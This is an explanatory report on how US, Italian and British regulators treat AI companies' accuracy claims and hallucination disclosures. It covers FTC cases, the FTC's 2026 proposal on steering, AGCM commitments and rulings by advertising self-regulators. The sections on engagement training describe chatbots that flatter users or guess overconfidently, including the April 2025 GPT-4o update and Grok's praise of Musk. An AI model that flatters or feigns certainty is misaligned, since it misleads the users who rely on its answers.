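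An accurate warning in small print does not make a misleading headline acceptable. The FTC and the courts consider an advertisement's overall impression, and few people read the terms of service before forming that impression. The notice under a chat box that a chatbot can make mistakes is much easier to see than a contract clause, but someone who subscribes because of an advertisement may see it only after paying. The notice may also be too general to correct a specific claim.

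### The test applied to one slogan

In its 2026 proposal, the FTC quotes AI companies' slogans, including "Like an expert in your pocket." This slogan contains no number and no promise about any subject, and Sayyed considers it a clear example of puffery. To treat it as a factual claim, the FTC would probably need evidence that people take it to mean something specific, such as that the chatbot's answers are as reliable as an expert's.

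A survey could provide that evidence. Researchers might show the slogan to one group and "Like a notebook in your pocket" to another, then ask both groups how reliable the product's answers are compared with a professional's. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40% of the people who saw the word "expert" answered "about the same", compared with 15% of the others. The 25-percentage-point difference would measure what the word conveyed. Sayyed cites a 2017 appeals court decision that accepted consumer surveys as evidence of an implied claim.

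Materiality would be easy to establish, because the FTC normally presumes that claims about performance, health or safety matter to consumers. The company would then have to produce the evidence for its claim. A high score on a law exam would not be enough if the advertisement had led people to expect expert answers to medical and tax questions as well. Before the advertisement appeared, the company would need to have tested its model against real experts on the kinds of questions its customers ask.

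The setting could also change the result. The slogan is probably puffery on a billboard, but it comes much closer to a claim about medical reliability in a commercial where a worried parent describes a child's fever and then relaxes on reading the chatbot's answer. If the company instead wrote that its chatbot answers tax questions as accurately as an accountant, the claim would be clear without a survey.

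The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that makes a precise claim about accuracy needs evidence and is open to challenge, while one that uses a slogan suggesting authority avoids both unless someone can prove what consumers took the slogan to mean. This protects ordinary salesmanship, but it also makes publishing an error rate riskier than calling a product an expert.

### Cases about what AI products could do

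DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had not employed any lawyers. DoNotPay also sold a service that supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address.

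DoNotPay settled the case by agreeing to pay $193,000, to tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features, and to stop claiming that its service could replace a professional unless it had evidence. The FTC did not need to show how often the documents were wrong, because the company had no tests to support its comparison with lawyers. This is the closest the FTC has come to a case about a chatbot sold as an expert, but the FTC objected to DoNotPay's advertisements, not to how sure the chatbot sounded.

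Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin when half the texts are AI-written.

The FTC alleged that the model behind Workado's detector was suited only to academic writing, although the company said it had used a wider range of material. An accuracy figure can be roughly right for one kind of text and badly wrong for another. The same problem arises when a company uses a chatbot's exam scores to suggest that it is good at everything. The final order of August 2025 did not make Workado pay anything, but it requires the company to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work, keep that evidence, and notify eligible customers about the settlement.

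The FTC also challenged claims about AI products that don't answer questions. Evolv claimed that its AI security scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student, while laptops and water bottles set off alarms. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. IntelliVision advertised facial recognition software with no gender or racial bias, trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company lacked adequate evidence that the software was unbiased and had trained it on images of only about 100,000 people. Its settlement prohibits such claims without proper testing.

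The FTC's cases against Air AI and Growth Cave were mainly about familiar promises of money, which both companies used AI to make more plausible. Air AI sold a conversational system that was supposed to replace human sales and customer service staff, and the FTC sued it in August 2025 over promises about earnings, business growth and refunds. In the Growth Cave case, the FTC objected to claims that customers could earn large sums with software that did much of the work for them.

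The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF oppose much of what the FTC wants to do about AI, but their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) describes most of these cases as a proper use of the FTC's powers, because each was about what a company told consumers its product could do. Sayyed agrees that the FTC needs no new legal theory to challenge claims that a product can, for example, replace a lawyer or detect weapons.

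The money at stake has been modest. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped it from going directly to a federal court to recover customers' money under the provision it had used for decades. An order exposes a company to fines if it breaks the rules again, and a public case can damage its reputation. But the likely penalty for one exaggerated claim would do little to deter a large AI company that could earn far more from a successful advertising campaign.

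### State cases and chatbots that claim a licence

The case that dealt most directly with hallucinations came from Texas. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement after an investigation found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such measure, and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

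A rate that low is very hard to verify. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, a hospital that checked 100,000 summaries would still have a 37% chance of finding no severe errors. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on which errors counted as severe, so the hospital couldn't judge the rate without knowing, for example, whether a wrong date counted or only a wrong dose.

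States have also acted against chatbots presented as professionals. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI developers from using wording in advertisements or products that suggests a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. In August 2025, Texas began investigating whether Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, were misleadingly presented as mental health tools. In 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

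A false claim to hold a licence is relatively easy to prove, because a state knows whom it has licensed. The California law is unusual in covering how a chatbot talks as well as how its maker advertises it. But a chatbot that claims no qualifications can give a wrong diagnosis while sounding like a doctor and not break such a rule.

### Why tone is missing from the cases

Few if any American enforcement cases challenge a general-purpose chatbot for sounding more certain than it should. Such a case would be harder to bring than one about an advertised accuracy rate. The FTC would have to show that an unhedged answer amounts to a claim about the answer's reliability, and that users understand it that way. It would also need a standard for how much confidence is too much. A company could reply that its model answers millions of different questions, that most of the answers are right, and that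 an on-screen notice warns users that some may be wrong.

In 2023 the Washington Post published a list of documents that the FTC had demanded from OpenAI, including any research or surveys on how well consumers understood the accuracy and reliability of the company's products. Such records could show whether OpenAI knew that people overestimated ChatGPT. The inquiry has not led to any publicly known complaint. Italian regulators have gone further by obtaining commitments from chatbot companies on warnings about hallucinations.

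The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, submitted a comment to the FTC titled *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). FDD argues that fluent, authoritative wording can make a language model seem more reliable than it is, and uses this to support a demand that companies disclose when answers depend on foreign state media. It does not ask the FTC to act against unjustified confidence itself.

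### The proposal of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for public comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to write a statement addressing state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC statement on AI bias lacks conviction* (2026) notes that the proposal came almost four months after the deadline. The two commissioners who voted, both Republicans, approved it.

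The FTC begins its argument with AI companies' marketing, citing Anthropic's claim that Claude is accurate, xAI's "truth-seeking" slogan for Grok, and similar material from OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). From these and other examples, the FTC concludes that AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer the technology and available resources allow.

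The FTC argues that consumers rely on this promise. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* reports that the agency cites one AI developer's finding that people accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC considers a company likely to be acting deceptively if it steers its system towards some other goal without telling users. Its main example is a model trained to alter factual answers to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices.

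The proposal does not treat hallucinations as deceptive when they result from the limits of the technology. The FTC could still act against companies that misstate how often hallucinations happen, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). It could challenge a claim like the one Pieces made without a new legal theory, since an error rate is an ordinary factual claim about a product.

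A company could pursue goals other than accuracy if it told users clearly enough. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm that advises advertisers, describes the standard as fairly demanding. Neither a clause in the terms of service nor a single notice later moved into small print would be enough. The further a system departed from what people expect, the more visible and persistent the notice would have to be.

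Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, contrasts the proposal with the FTC's earlier AI work, which dealt mainly with claims about capabilities. In the Workado case, the FTC compared an advertised accuracy figure with a measured one. Under the proposal, it would compare what customers expect a company to aim for with what the company trained its model to do, and most of the evidence about that training is inside the company.

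### Training for engagement

The FTC's leading examples concern political bias, but its reasoning could apply equally to a company that trains a chatbot to keep people coming back. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) lists profit among the possible motives for steering that the FTC identifies, and the agency says the motive makes no legal difference. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound wants an honest assessment. If the company has trained the model to give the answer most likely to earn a thumbs-up, the answer serves a goal the user did not choose and probably doesn't know about.

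The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings, is an obvious candidate for an FTC case, but the agency would struggle to show intent. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) quotes the FTC as concerned about designs that make a system "intentionally produc[e] a worse output in service of another objective". OpenAI thought the ratings would make answers better, and it withdrew the update within days. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that had measured a loss of accuracy and kept the new version because more users returned.

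The exemption for hallucinations makes unjustified confidence harder to classify. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that developers choose when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty. OpenAI's SimpleQA results support this: the company's newer small model made far fewer errors, mainly because it abstained more often. Part of a model's error rate is therefore a design choice, though no design could remove every error.

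Suppose a company finds that abstentions drive users away and adjusts its model to guess more often. The resulting errors come from both the model's lack of knowledge and the company's decision to have it guess in order to keep users. A court could reasonably attribute them to a technological limitation or to a commercial decision, and the proposal doesn't settle which. If the FTC excused all of them as hallucinations, it would overlook the commercial decision most relevant to overconfidence.

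Companies would also have a defence based on what users expect. The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several goals at once and that this is often what consumers want. Most people would expect a chatbot to be polite and to refuse to help with a crime, and neither requires false answers. A survey could find out whether they also expect it to trade some accuracy for a more satisfying conversation. Several commenters criticise the FTC for offering no evidence about what users expect.

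The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not tell people that user ratings influence the answers. If OpenAI disclosed this where people would see it every day, it might lose more customers than the training had gained. That risk could make the rule effective against engagement training, if the FTC ever chose to apply it that way.

### What accuracy means

Many critics argue that the FTC has no workable measure of accuracy. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. No regulator could establish which list was the best possible output, and the same is true of marriage advice or a draft of a persuasive essay.

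The objection is much weaker for factual questions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, although they reject judging a whole language model as accurate or inaccurate. Sayyed would limit the policy to things someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named. Calibration would also fit that limit because an investigator can measure it, but the FTC did not propose measuring it.

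In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) also rejects the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which were trained mostly on photographs of white men and worked less well on other people. Correcting that imbalance made the systems more accurate overall. In its case against IntelliVision, the FTC likewise treated unequal performance as something a company must test for before making claims about it.

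Sayyed finds the evidence about consumers thin. The finding that people accept over 90% of answers unchecked comes from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. It may show that people rely on chatbots, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train them. Without a count of how many unchecked answers were wrong, it doesn't show overreliance either. Sayyed also objects that the FTC combined different companies' slogans into one industry-wide promise, although it usually examines each company's claims and how consumers understand them.

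### Free speech and the limits of the FTC's authority

Public Knowledge and its co-signatories compare the proposal to a hypothetical rule for newspapers. An agency could observe that newspapers promise the truth and that readers rely on them, then require any paper it considered ideological to change its reporting or print a permanent warning. Such a rule would plainly violate the First Amendment, and the groups argue that choices about how to train a language model deserve similar protection. They also object that the proposal would require a company to publish a statement condemning its own values.

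The constitutional question is less settled than the newspaper comparison suggests. Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court has protected social media companies' choices about which posts to display but has not decided whether that protection covers training AI models. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is convincing when a company advertises a false error rate, but less so if the agency must decide which account of a disputed historical event is accurate before it can identify the deception.

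The FTC's choice of examples makes the problem worse. It warns about "equity" and left-wing ideology but exempts some safety restrictions, without explaining why consumers would expect those and not the others. Jindia and colleagues call this viewpoint discrimination. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories add that the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but took no action against xAI after changes to Grok led the chatbot to praise Elon Musk extravagantly and raise "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. A neutral rule against undisclosed steering would cover politics, flattery and commerce, and would be easier to defend in court.

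The FTC also claims that federal law overrides state laws that would force a company to deceive consumers, and cites Colorado's AI law as an example. That law covers systems that influence important decisions such as hiring and lending, so it has little to do with a chatbot's tone. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress can displace such laws, and that complying with them is not deceptive. Sayyed adds that a company could obey Colorado's law and tell users that it does, which would satisfy both governments.

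A policy statement also has little legal force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls it normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories point out that the Federal Communications Commission adopted a policy statement on internet access in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because a policy statement gives an agency no new powers. The FTC would still have to prove deception case by case, although the threat of an expensive investigation might change how companies behave before any court ruled.

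### Support for parts of the proposal

Several critics agree that a company should not tell customers one thing about its system and secretly design it to do another. Sayyed supports the FTC's positions that AI is not exempt from consumer law, that motive is irrelevant, and that hidden disclaimers do not correct a prominent false impression. FDD welcomes the proposal as an important step and also wants companies that advertise accuracy to keep records of their main data sources as part of the evidence for their claims. ZwillGen thinks the existing duty to substantiate claims is a better tool than a new theory of steering. Other commenters suggest different forms of disclosure.

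Requiring companies to substantiate their reliability claims would be safer, because a court can compare a claim with a test. But this works only when the claims are specific enough to test. With its proposal, the FTC is trying to reach companies that promise reliability through slogans and the general nature of their products. The proposal's critics have not offered an equally direct way to do this.

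Sayyed raises a reason for caution that the FTC does not discuss. Under its 1983 policy, the agency looks closely before acting on products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because dissatisfied customers can punish the seller themselves. Many chatbots are cheap, constantly used and easy to compare. Sayyed concedes that some answers are harder to evaluate. The market gives users much weaker protection for those answers, which make chatbots partly a credence good.

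The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version since. A final version would not create new legal duties by itself.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. The agency's demands reportedly cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

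Most of the reported subjects have little to do with overconfident answers, and a request for marketing materials doesn't mean the FTC considers them false. The agency may want to compare what the companies promised about safety with what happened in the incidents. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The FTC could still use the marketing materials to answer questions that outside researchers can't. A company's files may include the tests it had when it approved a claim, earlier drafts that lawyers rejected as too strong, and surveys of what customers took the final version to mean. If the FTC also obtains A/B test results, it could check whether a company ever chose a more confident version of its chatbot after learning that this version was less accurate.

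## Italian hallucination cases and advertising regulators' rulings

American regulators have built their cases on claims that companies made, while Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), has pursued chatbot companies for information they left out. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, offered its chatbot free and told the authority that it had run no advertising campaign in Italy (AGCM, 2025). A regulator would therefore have had little advertising to examine for false claims.

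AGCM enforces consumer law as well as competition law. Between April and June 2025 it opened investigations into three companies: DeepSeek; Mistral AI, the French developer of the chatbot Le Chat; and ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose app Nova AI gives access to other companies' models. It suspected all three of failing to tell users clearly that answers could contain hallucinations. By late April 2026 it had closed the three cases without finding an infringement or imposing a fine, in exchange for legally binding commitments from the companies.

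### Silence as an unfair practice

The legal basis is the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which Italy wrote into its Consumer Code. The directive bans misleading omissions as well as misleading claims. A company breaks it by leaving out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed choice, if the omission is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information, wording it obscurely or giving it too late counts as leaving it out.

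AGCM explained its reasoning in letters to the companies, which Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, later quoted at length. According to the letter quoted in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), choosing DeepSeek over a competitor's chatbot is a commercial decision, and users need to know about hallucinations to make it. Without a proper warning, they would choose wrongly believing they could rely fully on the answers, and might then make further mistakes by acting on those answers in matters of health, money or law.

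Using a free chatbot can count as a commercial decision. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that AGCM relied on Italian court rulings that consumer protection also covers free goods and services. The EU's Court of Justice has also read the term "commercial decision" broadly, holding in 2013 that it includes a shopper's decision to enter a shop.

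The claim about users' mistaken belief is harder to support. AGCM's letter, as quoted, cites no survey of how reliable Italians thought DeepSeek was. European law doesn't strictly require one, because the directive treats the average consumer as a legal standard rather than a statistical one and lets authorities and courts judge how such a person would typically react. This makes an omission case easier to bring than an American case about an implied claim, for which the FTC may need outside evidence. AGCM also didn't have to establish how many people the missing warnings had misled.

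### What users saw before the investigations

DeepSeek displayed a notice in its chat window, "AI-generated, for reference only". It appeared in English even when the user wrote and DeepSeek answered in Italian. AGCM considered the notice too generic for an average consumer to understand that the answer might be invented. The homepage, registration and log-in pages had no warning.

DeepSeek's terms of use were much blunter. They warned that answers might contain errors or omissions, told users not to act on them, and made users solely responsible for the consequences if they did. To read this, an Italian user had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage, click a link under "Legal & Safety" and understand English. Like Microsoft with Copilot, DeepSeek had put its strongest warning in its legal terms, where it did more to protect the company than to inform users.

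Mistral displayed no warning in Le Chat's window on computers or phones, according to the letter quoted in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025). Mistral acknowledged in its help centre that Le Chat "can occasionally respond with incorrect answers or facts", but computer users had to go through four screens to reach that page, which seemed to exist only in English and French. To reach the terms of service in the app, users had to log in, then click a profile icon, a three-dot icon and a menu entry.

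Nova AI was the most extreme case. ScaleUp advertised it as "a revolutionary AI chatbot" and sold weekly and monthly subscriptions, but AGCM found no mention of hallucinations on the website, in the app or in the terms, according to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026). AGCM inferred that Nova AI could hallucinate because the companies behind the underlying models, such as OpenAI and Google, warned their own users about it. ScaleUp resold the models without those warnings. Users who don't know whose model they are using are the most likely to miss such a warning, and AGCM also complained that ScaleUp was unclear about which models Nova AI used, sometimes naming only ChatGPT and Gemini and sometimes Claude and DeepSeek as well.

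| | Earlier notice in the chat | Other mentions of errors | New notice in the chat (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated, for reference only", in English | Terms of use, in English | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of answers, which may contain inaccuracies." |
| Le Chat | None | Help centre and terms, apparently not in Italian | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more." |
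| Nova AI | None | None | "AI answers may not be accurate. Be sure to check that information is correct." |

ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations* (2025), from the Italian branch of a European consumer advice network, reports that AGCM cited DeepSeek's response to a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989, which was "Let's talk about something else". This example has been widely repeated, but neither AGCM's final decision nor the letter as AGCOM quotes it includes it. The response also isn't a hallucination, because DeepSeek declined to answer, though it may be censoring the topic.

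### The companies' defences

DeepSeek argued that no developer has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it was doing what a diligent company should by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources. It also thought its users were already sufficiently informed. It said that, besides the notice in the chat window, it added a similar line to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

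The first argument misses the point, because AGCM had not accused DeepSeek of producing hallucinations, and a company has more reason to warn people about them if they are hard to eliminate. The second is a fair point about where the warning was, but "for reference only" is an odd way to word it, since people consult reference books expecting them to be right.

Mistral offered a bolder defence, which AGCM (2026) summarises in its decision on Le Chat. The company argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, that its help centre had a page on the subject, that the terms appeared in a pop-up window on first use, and that the answers themselves generally suggested checking or consulting a professional where necessary. It also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before May 29, 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy through the telephone company Iliad. AGCM opened its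 case five days after that date.

Mistral's argument that people already know chatbots make mistakes deserves more attention than it got. If Mistral was right, a general notice would tell people nothing new, and leaving it out could hardly change their decisions. But people can know that chatbots make mistakes and still underestimate how often, or fail to recognize a particular mistake. This reply also counts against the remedy AGCM accepted, because a notice that mistakes are possible doesn't tell people how common they are or which answers are wrong. AGCM did not have to resolve the question, because the case ended with commitments offered by Mistral.

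### The commitments

All three companies agreed to put a permanent notice in Italian next to the box where users type. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), they also expanded what they tell people before a purchase or registration. On DeepSeek's registration page, the warning comes before the button that creates the account. This timing matters under the directive because a warning shown only after sign-up comes too late to inform the decision to register.

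DeepSeek promised to translate its terms into Italian, which AGCM called the first national version of the company's site. DeepSeek also promised a second notice at the end of answers about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects. This notice is slightly better targeted than a fixed line under every answer, but like other warnings tied to a subject, it doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong.

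Mistral rewrote its terms to state that its products "are not authoritative or infallible sources of information" and that users should not treat the answers as their only source of truth. Few AI companies have denied so plainly that their products are oracles. But this statement is one click away from the chat, while the notice users regularly see warns only of possible mistakes. In the phone app, where space is short, Mistral reduced that notice to "Possible errors in answers" and a link.

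Besides having to warn users about Nova AI, ScaleUp agreed to describe it as a single interface to several models and to show what each subscription includes before anyone pays (PPC Land, 2026). Nova AI passes questions to other companies' models and doesn't combine or improve their answers. A customer who thought several models conferred on each question would have trusted the answers too much, however well calibrated each model was.

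AGCM judged the new notices by their wording, language, typography and position. It approved of the word "always" in DeepSeek's notice and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. Neither the DeepSeek nor the Mistral decision cites a test of whether people who see such a notice check more answers, although experiments can settle that question.

### DeepSeek's promise to reduce errors

DeepSeek went further than the other two companies by committing to make its models hallucinate less. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), which sets out its commitments, describes work at three stages. The company filters unreliable text out of the training data. It then trains the model on specially written questions and answers, and uses a reward model that identifies and penalises hallucinations. Finally, it lets the finished chatbot search the internet and prioritises authoritative sources.

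By penalising invented facts, the reward model could offset preference training's tendency to encourage confident guesses, provided it can detect those inventions. DeepSeek doesn't explain how its reward model does this or how it treats an answer of "I don't know".

It is also unclear how much of this was new. DeepSeek wrote that it had already built questions and answers of this kind, optimised the reward model and given the chatbot a search function. The document contains no current error rate and no target. PPC Land points out that DeepSeek has to report that it carried out the measures, not that errors became rarer. It could therefore fulfil the commitment without reducing hallucinations.

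AGCM nevertheless praised the plan as an experiment in self-correction for AI models. It also wrote that the notices would have been enough without the plan, so the plan's lack of a target probably didn't affect the outcome. A more demanding authority could have asked for a test on a fixed set of Italian questions, repeated after a year. But it would have had to decide which questions to include and what counts as a hallucination, and a company facing no finding of wrongdoing might have refused the test.

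### Closure and its limits

Under the Consumer Code, AGCM can accept commitments that remove the suspected unfairness and close a case without deciding whether the company broke the law. The commitments then bind the company, and AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million for ignoring them. If the company repeatedly ignores them, AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days. AGCM can also reopen the case if the facts change or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information.

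This procedure gave Italian users a visible warning within about a year, which is faster than most litigation. But it produced no ruling. No court or authority has decided that a chatbot without a hallucination warning breaks European consumer law, so another company could still argue that it doesn't. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that the DeepSeek decision imposes no direct obligations on other providers, though it shows them what AGCM considers effective.

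On November 16, 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported a new AGCM case against Use AI, which sells access to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek through one subscription. The alleged failings include poor information about hallucinations, trial offers that turn into paid subscriptions, usage limits and the 14-day right to cancel. The business resembles Nova AI's, so either the earlier settlement did not affect resellers as a group or Use AI ignored it.

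A company that voluntarily displays a notice can lose customers to rivals that don't, but requiring the notice on every chatbot removes that risk. Case-by-case commitments remove it only partly. They also set a low standard, since the new Italian notices do little more than match the one ChatGPT already displayed.

### Two regulators and the meaning of a chatbot

AGCM had to ask AGCOM for an opinion in each case because the companies operated online. AGCOM declined each time and claimed jurisdiction itself. It enforces in Italy the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, and it argued that the chatbots work as search engines because they collect information from many websites and return a single answer. AGCOM described them as a portal of access to digital knowledge.

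In reply, AGCM typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google, DeepSeek and Le Chat. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while the two chatbots replied that they were well and asked how the user was. AGCM also observed that people use chatbots to solve equations and write poems, and that the models often answer from their training without searching the web. AGCM added that even if AGCOM were right, the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law intact.

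The dispute is mostly about jurisdiction, but the two descriptions imply different expectations. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will assume that each answer is based on a web page, but AGCM argues that often there is no such page. AGCOM reserved the right to act on its own, so a company that has settled with one regulator may still face action from the other.

### What the AI Act requires

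According to BDK Advokati, the EU's AI Act would not have obliged DeepSeek or ScaleUp to warn users about hallucinations. Article 50, which contains the Act's main transparency duties towards the public, requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and to mark artificially generated content so that software can detect it. Both duties concern the origin of the content, so a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI meets the first even if it then invents a court case.

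The Act regulates accuracy for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to assess loan applicants. Their providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, along with the measures used. A general chatbot answering a question about a rash doesn't normally count as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models must also document capabilities and limitations for companies that build products on them. ScaleUp's customers would have gained little from this, since the developer owes the documentation to those companies and not to the people who read the answers.

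European law therefore has fairly detailed rules on disclosing accuracy, but they apply only to a narrow group of systems. Everything else falls under a broad, vague duty not to mislead, which AGCM used because the disclosure rules didn't apply. A false claim of accuracy in an advertisement would also count as a misleading action under the directive.

### The National Advertising Division

The advertising industry also regulates itself, and its rulings deal more directly with the claims in AI companies' marketing. In the United States, the main self-regulatory body is the National Advertising Division, part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. It reviews advertisements that competitors complain about and others that it selects itself. The advertiser has to supply evidence for its claims, and the division recommends that it keep, change or drop each one. The advertiser can appeal to a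 separate panel, the National Advertising Review Board.

The process is voluntary and carries no fines. If an advertiser refuses to take part or follow a recommendation, the division can make the refusal public and refer the case to the FTC or another agency, which can decline to act. Most advertisers comply, partly because a referral could bring a government investigation and partly because they want the system to restrain their competitors too.

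In April 2025 the division ruled on Apple's advertising for Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones and other devices. Apple's web page had the words "Available Now" above descriptions of features that included a more capable version of the voice assistant Siri. Apple released several of these features only in the months after the iPhone 16 went on sale, and it had still not released the improved Siri by the time of the ruling. Apple had disclosed the timing in footnotes and small print, which the division found neither clear enough nor close enough to the main claim. The division recommended that Apple change or drop the wording. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to comply, and it had already withdrawn a video about the new Siri.

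In its review of Microsoft 365 Copilot, published that June, the division examined Microsoft's advertising claim that 67%, 70% and 75% of users said they were more productive after progressively longer periods of use. The figures were supported by a study in which people reported on their own productivity. The division concluded that the study showed a perception of productivity and did not support an objective claim about it, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

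This distinction applies well beyond office software. A worker who accepts a fluent draft without checking it will feel more productive than a colleague who spends ten minutes finding the mistake in it. Satisfaction surveys are weak evidence of a chatbot's accuracy for the same reason.

The division also found that Microsoft could confuse customers by calling several products "Copilot". It accepted many of the company's descriptions of what the assistant does inside programs such as Word and Excel. But a related chat tool needed manual steps to produce similar results, and the division recommended that Microsoft disclose this clearly. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations.

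Apple's case was about release dates and Microsoft's was about functions and time saved, so neither ruling examined whether an AI system's answers were true. The division could apply the same method to a claim that a system gives expert answers, but it would first have to decide that the claim was specific enough to need evidence. A company that used a vague slogan would argue that the slogan was puffery.

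### The Advertising Standards Authority

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is also independent of government and is funded by a levy on advertising. Anyone can complain for free, and a single complaint can lead to a ruling. The code it applies covers paid advertisements and marketing on companies' own websites and social media accounts. Advertisers must hold documentary evidence for claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective.

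Under another rule in the code, qualifications "may clarify but must not contradict the claims that they qualify". If a company advertised a chatbot that "answers your tax questions like an accountant" and added a footnote telling people not to use it for tax advice, the footnote would contradict the claim and so would not make the advertisement compliant. A footnote explaining that the chatbot had matched accountants on 200 questions about personal income tax would clarify the claim and give the ASA a result to check.

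The ASA cannot fine anyone, but it publishes its rulings. If an advertiser won't comply, the ASA can ask newspapers, broadcasters and websites to refuse the advertisement, ask search engines to remove paid links to it, or require the advertiser to submit future material for approval. It can also refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. This legal backing became stronger in April 2025, when Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gained the power to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law without first going to court.

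Both systems share a weakness with the Italian commitments, since they usually change only a company's future conduct. The company withdraws the claim, but the customers it attracted keep whatever impression they formed.

### Correcting a belief that outlasts the advertisement

American regulators have occasionally gone further. From 1921, the makers of Listerine mouthwash falsely advertised that it helped prevent colds and sore throats. In 1975 the FTC ordered the manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, to correct this claim in its next $10 million of Listerine advertisements, roughly its average annual spending on them. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1977. The court removed the opening words "Contrary to prior advertising" as unnecessarily humiliating, but kept the statement that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats or make them less severe.

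The court accepted the order because the advertisements had helped create a false belief that would probably persist after they stopped. Later research found that the corrections weakened the belief without eliminating it, which was about as much as a year or so of corrections could have done after half a century of advertising.

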